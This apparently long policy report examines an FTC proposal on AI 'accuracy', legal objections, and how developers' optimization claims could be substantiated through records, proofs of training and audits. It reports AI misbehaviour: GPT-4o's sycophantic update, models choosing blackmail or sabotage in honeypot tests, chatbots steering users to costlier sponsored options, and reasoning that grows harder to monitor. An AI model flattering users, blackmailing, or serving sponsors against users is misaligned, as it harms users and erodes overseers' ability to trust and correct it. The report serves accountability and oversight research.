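The groups' main objection was that the First Amendment protects the choice of a model's training data, rewards and instructions, which they argued is a form of expression, like editing a newspaper. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. The Court added that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business advocacy group, took the same side in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026), and its lawyer Zac Morgan warned against a "Federal Truth Commission".

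Sayyed was more careful about *Moody*. The Court didn't decide whether training an AI model is expression, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised AI as an open question in a separate opinion. He still thought the one-sided examples made the proposal vulnerable, because they suggest that the FTC wants to correct the viewpoint of AI answers. The groups inferred the same from the proposal's origins in the two executive orders, one of which lists ideas the administration dislikes.

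The groups compared the policy to a hypothetical rule for newspapers. An agency would declare that newspapers implicitly promise the truth, then require any paper with an undisclosed ideology to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Such a rule would plainly be unconstitutional, which makes the comparison a strong argument against the concealment theory as the FTC presented it.

This argument is weak against a substantiation rule. Suppose a newspaper advertises subscriptions with the line "restaurants never pay for our reviews", but restaurants do pay. A regulator could challenge the advertisement without deciding whether any review was fair. The groups accepted this kind of distinction when they wrote that the FTC keeps its authority over AI companies' marketing claims but may not regulate the substance of what the companies' systems say.

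Courts have long allowed the government to punish fraud and misleading advertising, but the First Amendment limits the remedy. In POM Wonderful, the court relied on the First Amendment when it struck down a requirement of two clinical trials. A developer could similarly argue that an order demands more evidence than necessary if it requires several expensive audits before the developer can say anything about its training.

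Requiring disclosure raises a separate problem, because the First Amendment also protects people from having to speak. The Supreme Court allowed an exception in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), after a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees but didn't mention that they might still owe costs. The state could require him to add "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his terms. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Court refused to extend the exception to a notice about state-funded abortions that California required some pregnancy centres to post.

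The three groups argued that the FTC's disclaimer falls outside the exception because a company would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. Sayyed saw the same danger but thought the FTC could avoid it by asking only for a factual description of a system's objectives and limits. Under that approach, a company might disclose that it trains on ratings from paid reviewers and on whether users return. It would not have to say "We have subordinated the truth to equity," an admission it might sincerely dispute.

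A rule that developers must hold evidence for their claims avoids much of this difficulty. The developer chooses its own claim and keeps the supporting records, which the FTC can request. It doesn't have to publish anything, and it can usually end the obligation by dropping the claim. The three groups complained that the FTC had reversed this ordinary remedy by requiring a company to build its product to match the FTC's reading of the company's description, or carry a disclaimer.

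They also raised an objection that a better-drafted rule might not cure. Even a nonbinding statement can silence people, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a case about a Rhode Island commission that pressured booksellers by sending them lists of objectionable books. Developers might change their models just to avoid an investigation. A requirement to substantiate claims could also be used to harass disfavoured companies, since even an innocent company would have to spend time and money producing its records. The risk is smaller when the FTC must start from a specific sentence in the company's advertising.

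### Colorado and preemption

Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict. The FTC reasoned that Section 5 would therefore preempt a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers. It cited Colorado, which it said pressures companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts.

Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its original AI rules. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the three groups, it covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must provide documentation, and businesses that use their systems must notify the people affected. The groups found nothing in it that requires anyone to deceive or to suppress accuracy.

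Sayyed argued more generally that deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, so a company can change its model to comply with Colorado's law and tell its users that it has. The FTC's section on disclosure allows this, and Steptoe read it as a way to comply with both state and federal law. Sayyed anticipated the possible FTC objection that a prominent, permanent warning would drive customers away, and argued that even a burdensome disclosure does not create a legal conflict.

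The proposal is also poorly suited to overriding state law. The only case the FTC cited on preemption was *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law on pipeline financing because Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate wholesale gas. Congress has given the FTC no comparable control over AI. The three groups thought *Comcast v. FCC* (2010) was a closer precedent. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a Federal Communications Commission order enforcing principles from a policy statement on internet access, because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". President Trump's December order also calls, in a separate section, for legislation to override state AI laws, which would hardly be necessary if the FTC could override them alone.

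The objectors included state attorneys general, who enforce similar laws. In a joint comment, they said they shared the FTC's concern about accuracy, but that the agency had started from the "flawed premise" that AI outputs are inherently neutral and seemed to misunderstand how state and federal consumer protection laws interact (State Attorneys General, 2026).

None of this affects the substantiation theory much, because a developer can obey Colorado's law while also holding evidence for its own claims. The documentation it prepares for Colorado may even help, since a record of how a hiring tool works would provide some of the evidence it needs to support its advertising.

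### The case for the proposal

Few organizations supported the proposal outright. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, called it an important step and wanted the FTC to go further. FDD argued in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that foreign governments shape AI answers by publishing large amounts of free propaganda for models to train on or retrieve. FDD's own research had found that state-aligned media were overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts. It also cited a 2026 study in *Nature* on how state control of the media influences language models.

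FDD argued that users have little chance of noticing when a chatbot's answers rely heavily on a hostile government's media. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and people who see an AI summary in their search results click on the sources it cites only 1% of the time. On this view, a company that knows about this reliance and doesn't disclose it has left out something material, much like a reviewer who hides a payment.

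Slant from Russian state media in training data is a real problem, but it doesn't fit the FTC's theory very well. The proposal concerns deliberate steering, and a developer whose training data contains Russian state media has not necessarily adopted any Russian aim. A reviewer who takes a hidden payment, by contrast, knows about it and has agreed to it. FDD's case would be stronger against a developer that had measured the slant, decided not to correct it and kept advertising objectivity.

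FDD recommends that developers that advertise accuracy be able to show where their major data sources come from and how they decide what shapes their models' answers. The FTC would encourage this through guidance rather than a new rule, and would count the records in a company's favour if questions arose later. The records would be fairly cheap to keep, and the IntelliVision case shows that they can refute a claim about training data. But they can't prove that a model is accurate, because a model can learn false things from respectable sources.

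The concealment theory also has a good argument behind it that doesn't depend on foreign propaganda or ideology. A substantiation rule by itself gives developers a reason to say less. A company that tells users what it optimizes for has to keep evidence and risks an investigation, while a competitor with worse aims can avoid both by saying nothing, and its users can't see those aims for themselves. A duty not to hide surprising aims would narrow that advantage, provided the FTC first found out what surprises users.

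Two free-market think tanks agreed with parts of the proposal, but both seem to have liked the FTC's complaint about state laws better than its solution. The Cato Institute wrote that the FTC had correctly drawn attention to free speech problems in those laws, but urged it to be restrained about its own authority under Section 5. R Street shared the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state rules, but warned that federal policing of algorithmic speech would open a "Pandora's Box".

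### Claims that both sides would test

Sayyed recommended revising the proposal, FDD wanted to extend it to foreign influence, and the three groups wanted the FTC to withdraw it, but all of them accept that a company should be able to support a specific factual claim about its product. Even the three groups wrote that ordinary deception law may apply if a company secretly designs a product to do something other than what it tells buyers. This version of the concealment theory, limited to companies that have made a statement, would cover a developer that falsely denies optimizing for time spent, and it doesn't require anyone to define accuracy.

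The groups also suggested that benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI models, could serve as "substantiation for claims that developers already voluntarily make about their models". They did not think benchmarks were reliable enough for the government to make every developer publish scores. They cited a review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, who found that benchmark designers often left what they were measuring undefined, or used a contested definition, and rarely ran statistical tests.

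The distinction between voluntary and compulsory use of metrics is reasonable. A developer that advertises "90% accurate on tax questions" has chosen what to measure and can pick a benchmark that fits. If the benchmark proves poor, the developer can withdraw or narrow the claim. A government that required a "helpfulness" score from every developer would first have to define helpfulness.

The groups also pointed to a proposal by Kalvin Khuu and colleagues to rewrite model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models, so that each safety claim appears next to the evidence for it. Others could then rerun the tests to check whether the evidence still holds. This would suit products whose models change several times a year, and the same format could work for optimization claims.

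Benchmarks are better evidence for claims about performance than for claims about training aims. Suppose one developer rewards its model only for correct answers, while another also rewards return visits. Their models could get identical scores on a set of tax questions, because the test gives the second model no opportunity to win a return visit at the user's expense. The scores would support both developers' claims about accuracy, but a buyer couldn't use them to determine which developer could truthfully deny training for engagement.

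## Company records as evidence

Their reward code would show the difference between those two developers, so nobody would need to infer it from the models' answers. A developer asked to substantiate an optimization claim would therefore probably start with its own files. The SEC also found its best evidence against Schwab in the company's own files. But a developer keeps many kinds of files, and each kind can support a claim under only some meanings of "optimized for".

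### Which records bear on which claim

| Record | Meaning of "optimized for" | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward definitions and their weights | Training objective | What the model learned from the rewards |
| Instructions to human raters | Training objective | Whether the raters followed them |
| Training data mixture | Training objective | Which habits the model took from the data |
| Test results and criteria used to approve a release | Business measure | Why one candidate did better than another |
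| Results of behaviour tests | Learned tendencies | Situations nobody tested |
| Dated copies of the system prompt | Deployment instructions | How closely the model follows them |
| Published behaviour guidelines | None directly | Whether training followed them |

Instructions to raters matter because they shape what the reward model measures. If a company tells its raters to choose the answer a user would enjoy most, the reward model measures enjoyment, even if the engineers named the variable "helpfulness".

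The data mixture can introduce an aim that appears nowhere in the reward code. A developer that fine-tunes its model on transcripts from a sales team will probably get a model that makes sales pitches, whatever behavior the developer rewards later. Release criteria are also easy to overlook, because a product team may set them without touching the training code.

Each of these records needs a date and a model version, because a reward definition from March is weak support for a claim about a model released in June.

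### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one of its releases in unusual detail. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. On April 29, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

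According to the May account, OpenAI scores answers during training with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec (the company's published behaviour guidelines), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

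OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal measures. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, which is less strange than it sounds. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.20 points of reward, and three changes each cut that lead by 0.08. (These numbers are invented.) After any one change the honest answer still leads by 0.12, but after all three the lead is

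$$0.20 - 3 \times 0.08 = -0.04,$$

so training now favours flattery. A developer could hold three accurate test reports, one for each change, and still have no evidence about the model it released.

OpenAI then tested the combined model. Its standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec discouraged it.

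The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal, because both measured whether people liked the answers. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same in the test. To support a claim about helpfulness, a developer needs at least one release test that doesn't depend on the user approval its system was trained for.

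OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the damage quickly, and began restoring an older version of the model the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

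In the April explanation, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is an improvement on counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the company didn't say how it would measure long-term satisfaction. It could ask people a month later whether some advice had worked out, or it could count renewed subscriptions. These measures would push the product in different directions, and outsiders could only tell which one OpenAI chose by seeing its internal definition.

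OpenAI wrote both explanations within days of its mistake, and they are its own account rather than the underlying records. They are still fairly credible, because OpenAI was admitting to things that made it look bad.

### The engagement measures behind the release

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that this was "controversial at the time".

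For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and gave some users the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

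OpenAI's own account fits this reporting but is vaguer, listing the A/B test measures as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". If the Times is right, those patterns included daily returns, a business measure that helped decide which version hundreds of millions of people got. Neither account says that OpenAI rewarded return visits in training. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, blurred the distinction between choosing a version and training it when it summarized the investigation as finding that OpenAI had "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates".

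GG, the version OpenAI went back to, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman had publicly called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A release record would ideally include this kind of trade-off, since a decision to accept some flattery in exchange for better code is highly relevant to a claim about what a product favours.

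In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, responded that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals", and repeated its August explanation for watching return visits. Her response leaves open how much return visits count when OpenAI chooses between versions. The claims about HH and the memo come from employees the Times didn't name, though several of them agreed on the main points. An agency with subpoena power could ask for the memo, the test results and the Slack channel.

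### Comparing the dates

This reporting doesn't show that OpenAI's post of August 4, 2025 was false. In the post, OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. It had released HH more than three months earlier and acknowledged the episode in the post. The October memo came two months afterwards. A company can describe its priorities accurately in August and change them in October, although it would then have to stop repeating the old description.

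The memo also concerned daily active users, which measures the number of people rather than the time they spend. If 1,000 people use a chatbot for ten minutes a day, and a year later 1,050 people use it for eight, daily users have risen by 5% and total time has fallen by 16%. OpenAI had already disclosed in an August post that it tracked return visits, and had added that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". A growth target for daily users is compatible with both statements. It is harder to reconcile with another line in the post, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention", since some readers would take that to rule out a target for bringing people back every day.

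A regulator could more usefully ask what OpenAI had in its files on August 4. To support its claim that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for, OpenAI would presumably need a way to measure that and a record of the measure affecting decisions. In the post, OpenAI said it was "improving how we measure real-world usefulness over the long term", so some measure existed, but perhaps not a very good one. Neither the Times reporting nor OpenAI's posts settle what the files contained, so the outcome of a case could depend on who had the burden of proof.

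### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The GPT-4o episode is a good reason not to treat published guidelines as evidence of a training objective. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy while OpenAI was training a model with a reward that encouraged it. OpenAI drew a similar lesson in May 2025, writing that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that goals need strong evaluations behind them. The guidelines still had some value as evidence, because OpenAI had published them before the release and outsiders could say that the model failed the company's own standard.

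Anthropic makes a stronger claim for its guidelines. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) presents itself as a detailed description of the company's intentions for Claude and says that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". The company is the authority on what it intends, so the description of its intentions can hardly be wrong, but the statement about behaviour is a factual claim about training and needs its own evidence.

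Some of that evidence appears in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which explains how Anthropic trains models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that follow it. In one experiment, this training cut the rate at which a model chose blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which Claude had rewritten its draft answers to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the rate of misbehaviour on similar scenarios was 19 times as high. These comparisons are much better evidence than the constitution itself, because they isolate what training on it changed.

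The researchers also found that, after this training, a model answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model. A developer therefore can't substantiate a claim about its model's values by having the model describe them.

A study by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also suggests that a partial training record can mislead. They trained models on documents about a set of behaviour guidelines before the usual fine-tuning on good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which guidelines the earlier documents discussed. An inspector who saw only the fine-tuning data could not tell the two models apart.

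### What EU law requires developers to write down

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act already requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the key design choices, the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Annex IV requires the same information for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants.

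The provider writes the documentation and doesn't have to publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. National authorities request it through the AI Office. Under the *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice, each request must state its legal basis and purpose. Ordinary buyers receive none of this information. Businesses that build products on a model receive some without asking, but the Act's list for them, Annex XII, doesn't include what the model is designed to optimise for.

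The provider of a high-risk system must finish the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must give national authorities and notified bodies (organizations that certify products) enough information to assess whether the system complies, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*.

Only the duty for general-purpose models, which took effect on August 2, 2025, applies now. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later for new models and will gain it in August 2027 for models that were already on the market (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that came into force that July postponed them (summarized by the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces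 new rules*). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

The duty in *Annex XI* to describe what a model is optimised for is narrow. The phrase about optimisation belongs to an item on the design of the model and its training process, so it most naturally means the training objective. "Helpfulness, as rated by human reviewers" might well be an acceptable answer. A provider could probably answer fully without mentioning that it chooses between versions of the model by how often users return. The annex also doesn't require proof that the description is right.

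Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe their evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, their adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. These records are relevant to what a model learned as well as what its developer rewarded.

The documentation could still matter in an advertising case. If a provider tells customers that its system is not rewarded for engagement but lists such a reward in its file for regulators, the file is evidence against the provider. The FTC has no automatic right to see a file prepared for EU regulators, but it could ask the company for a copy.

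### When training misses its aim

Even complete and honest records establish only what a developer intended, not what its model learned. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the two can differ greatly.

The researchers were trying to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in honeypots, fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios and kept only those in which the assistant did not misbehave. Training on these transcripts reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Anyone reading the training records would have found thousands of examples of good conduct and none of bad conduct.

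The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model, a reward model that Anthropic used in its ordinary training, but the results were even worse. They think the model wasn't well calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in these scenarios. Like the thumbs-up signal, its score was a proxy for good behaviour that failed to track it where it mattered.

Transcripts in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons worked much better. They cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. But training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A developer that advertises a test score should therefore record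 whether it trained on anything resembling the test, much as Workado must document how it kept its training and test data apart.

Training can generalize to situations unlike the training data, though. The best dataset in the study consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It matched the result of the largest honeypot dataset with about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and it also improved the model's results on a broader audit. The researchers don't fully understand why some of their methods generalize better than others, so a developer can't yet tell from its training records how the training will generalize and has to test the finished model.

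These experiments concerned blackmail and sabotage, mostly in two older Claude models, and not whether a chatbot favours its owner's revenue. Their percentages therefore don't carry over to claims about what a system is optimized for. The general problem does seem to carry over, and it persists in newer models. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

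Developers also keep transcripts of the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which can provide evidence of what a model is optimized for. However, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, transcripts that show no problems will become weaker evidence. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal computations instead.

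### Proofs of training

A regulator that receives a company's training records also needs to know that they belong to the model the company sells. Cryptography can help establish this, within limits.

The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A developer could publish the fingerprints of its reward code, its data list and its finished model on the day it makes a claim. If it later handed over altered files, the fingerprints wouldn't match. Matching fingerprints prove that the files existed on that date, but not that the developer used that code and data to train the model.

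To connect the files to the model, a developer can save copies of the model's parameters at regular points during training. Each stretch of training is a calculation of the form

$$W_{t+1} = F(W_t, D_t, R, s_t),$$

where $W_t$ is the set of parameters at the start of the stretch, $D_t$ the data, $R$ the reward code and $s_t$ the random numbers that the training program drew. An inspector can rerun a stretch and check that it ends close to the saved $W_{t+1}$. The match is rarely exact, because large computing clusters don't always add numbers in the same order, and a dishonest developer could try to hide small changes within the tolerance.

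Rerunning everything would take as much computation as training the model again, so the inspector would have to sample. If the developer falsified ten of 1,000 stretches and she reruns 300 at random, she has about a 3% chance of missing all ten. If the developer falsified only one, she has a 70% chance of missing it. This is a serious weakness, because a short burst of training can change behaviour a great deal, as the 3 million tokens of ethical advice did. Checking the final stages in full would help, since developers do most of the shaping of an assistant there.

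A zero-knowledge proof avoids both the sampling and the need to show anyone the files. It is a mathematical certificate that a calculation with given fingerprints was carried out correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the data or the parameters. That would suit developers who regard their reward code as a trade secret. However, producing the certificate takes far more computing than the calculation itself, and training a large language model is already one of the most expensive calculations companies perform.

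Even a perfect proof covers only the process up to the finished parameters. The company would also need to prove that it uses those parameters to answer its customers, for example with a similar certificate for individual answers or with secure chips that report which model they are running. This second proof would have to cover the system prompt as well. When OpenAI altered ChatGPT's instructions on a Sunday night in April 2025, it changed the chatbot's behaviour for everyone, but the model's fingerprint would have stayed the same.

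A proof of training also cannot show whether a reward measured the right thing. If OpenAI had certified every step of the April update, the certificate would have correctly confirmed that it trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up data with the weights in its files, even though the resulting model was sycophantic.

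## Tests and field studies of deployed systems

Records and certificates concern how a company made a system, but someone has to use the finished system to find out what it does. Outsiders can do much of this work without the developer's files.

A test is only useful if the system could fail it. Almost any decent answer is consistent with the claim "optimized for what is most helpful to you," so testers need a situation in which the advertised aim and a rival aim, such as revenue, would lead to different answers.

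### Turning a claim into a prediction

The simplest method is a paired test. The tester asks the same question twice and changes one thing that shouldn't matter if the claim is true.

| Claim | What the tester changes | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Ads do not influence the answers" | Whether a company is advertising | The chatbot recommends the company more often when it advertises |
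| "Optimized based on what's most helpful to you" | Whether the user first states a mistaken opinion | The chatbot gives the wrong answer more often after hearing the opinion |
| "We do not optimize for time spent" | Whether the user says she has what she needs | The chatbot is just as likely to prolong the conversation |

The ad claim is the easiest to test because it specifies what testers should vary. A failed test of the time-spent claim would be harder to interpret. A chatbot might ask needless follow-up questions because its developer rewarded long conversations, or because paid raters happened to like them. So a failed test is better evidence against a claim about behaviour than against a claim about training.

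Passing the test is similarly limited as evidence, even for the ad claim, because both halves of each pair use the same trained model. If a company had trained its model on material that favours its largest advertisers, the model would recommend them whether or not their ads were running, and the test would show no change. To detect this, a tester could compare advertisers with similar companies that don't advertise, using versions of the model from before and after the advertisers began paying. That comparison is much noisier, since products and reputations also change over time.

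### How much 3,000 unchanged answers prove

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent pairs, with and without a sponsor, and the recommended product never changes. The arithmetic is the same as for Pieces' hallucination rate. If the sponsor really changes the recommendation in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no changes is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

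The 95% upper bound on the rate of change is therefore about 0.1%. When none of $n$ pairs shows a change, the bound is approximately $3/n$, so 300 such pairs would give a bound of about 1%.

The 0.1% bound applies only to prompts like those the tester sampled. Results from 3,000 questions about hotels are weak evidence about answers on life insurance. Even a rate just under 0.1% would affect nearly 100,000 answers a week if a chatbot gives 100 million shopping answers in that time. No sample can prove that ads never influence an answer, but the law requires only a reasonable basis for the claim. A clean result from a sample this large, combined with records of a separate ad system, would be a good basis.

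The pairs also have to be independent. A tester who asks 30 questions 100 times each has 3,000 pairs but only 30 questions. If sponsorship can change the answers to some questions but not others, finding no changes in 30 questions is still consistent with up to 9.5% of questions being susceptible. Asking more questions is usually better than repeating the same ones.

In practice, a tester will rarely see zero changes, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and may recommend different hotels on two identical requests. A developer can fix the random numbers on its own servers, but an outsider can't. The outsider can count the direction of the changes instead. Random variation should move answers towards the sponsor about as often as away from it. Suppose that in 3,000 pairs, 150 recommendations move to the sponsor and 100 move away. The net shift is

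$$\frac{150-100}{3000} \approx 1.7\%,$$

with a 95% margin of error of about 1 percentage point. This would be decent evidence of influence, even though most of the changes were noise.

### Tests that put a sponsor in the prompt

Several groups ran tests of this kind in 2026. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but didn't require it. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

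Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Richer users can more easily afford the flight but gain nothing from it.

The researchers argued that because the system prompt only made a suggestion, the results show each model's default stance between user and company. Their basic point holds, but I would read the results more narrowly, because a suggestion from an operator is still a kind of instruction, and developers train models to follow operators.

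 The results are most relevant to a shop or travel site that gives its assistant such instructions while advertising impartial advice.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. The models were evidently able to compare the flights fairly, so inability doesn't explain the high rate.

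A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* came closer to testing an ordinary ad. Shryock (2026) reported in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each case appeared either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% of the time with it. In four cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

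The ads mostly shifted choices among clinically appropriate drugs and didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable ones, so an accuracy benchmark would have missed the effect. Most patients would have missed it too, because the models mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of sampled free-text responses.

The average hides large differences between companies. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an account on a French medical AI site, the effect was more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. The researchers tested versions from February 2026, so each company would need to repeat the test on the models it sells now.

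The researchers put the ad in the text the model read, whereas OpenAI says it selects ads in a separate system, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI's claim about ads is false. It is better evidence of what could happen if that separation failed, and it gives companies that do show ads to their models a reason not to assume the ads are harmless.

### Ads in the live product

Testing ChatGPT's real ads is harder because the tester doesn't control them. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Someone planning a dinner is more likely to see an ad for meal kits, and also more likely to get an answer that mentions meal kits. If a tester compared chats that had ads with chats that didn't, the answers would differ even if the ads had no influence on them.

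SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that the advertiser was not among the answer's cited sources in 96.37% of ad placements. SE Ranking sells search-marketing software. The study covered 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, according to Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*. Whether the 96.37% figure is reassuring depends on how often ChatGPT cites the same companies in similar answers without ads. If that rate is also 3.6%, the ads probably make no difference to citations. If it is 1%, something has more than tripled the rate.

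In February, OpenAI said that during its test, ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. SE Ranking later found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts. OpenAI may have changed its rules in the meantime, or may not count a question about buying vitamins as a health topic. Still, a regulator could ask about a discrepancy like this without knowing anything about how OpenAI trains its models.

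Researchers have also audited the ads with simulated accounts, known as sock puppets. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study in which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups. They collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations and found that lower-income accounts were more likely to get ads. This finding is about who sees ads, but a tester could use the same method to study ChatGPT's answers.

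Existing studies lack random assignment. OpenAI lets free users opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so a tester could open matched accounts, opt a random half out of ads, and ask the same questions from every account. The tester would have to trust that both groups get the same model. OpenAI could run a better-controlled version by switching ads off for a random set of users and comparing the products its answers recommend to each group.

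A tester also has to decide which parts of the output count as the answer. Microsoft's Copilot places ads below its response but introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Some users may well read that introduction as part of the answer.

### Flattery and manipulative design

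Chatbots can also serve their owners in ways other than advertising. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 AI models for "dark patterns", design tricks that push people towards things they didn't intend. It used 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, favouring the developer's own brand, and "user retention", defined as trying to foster a sense of friendship with the user. Three of the 14 models then judged all the answers, including their own.

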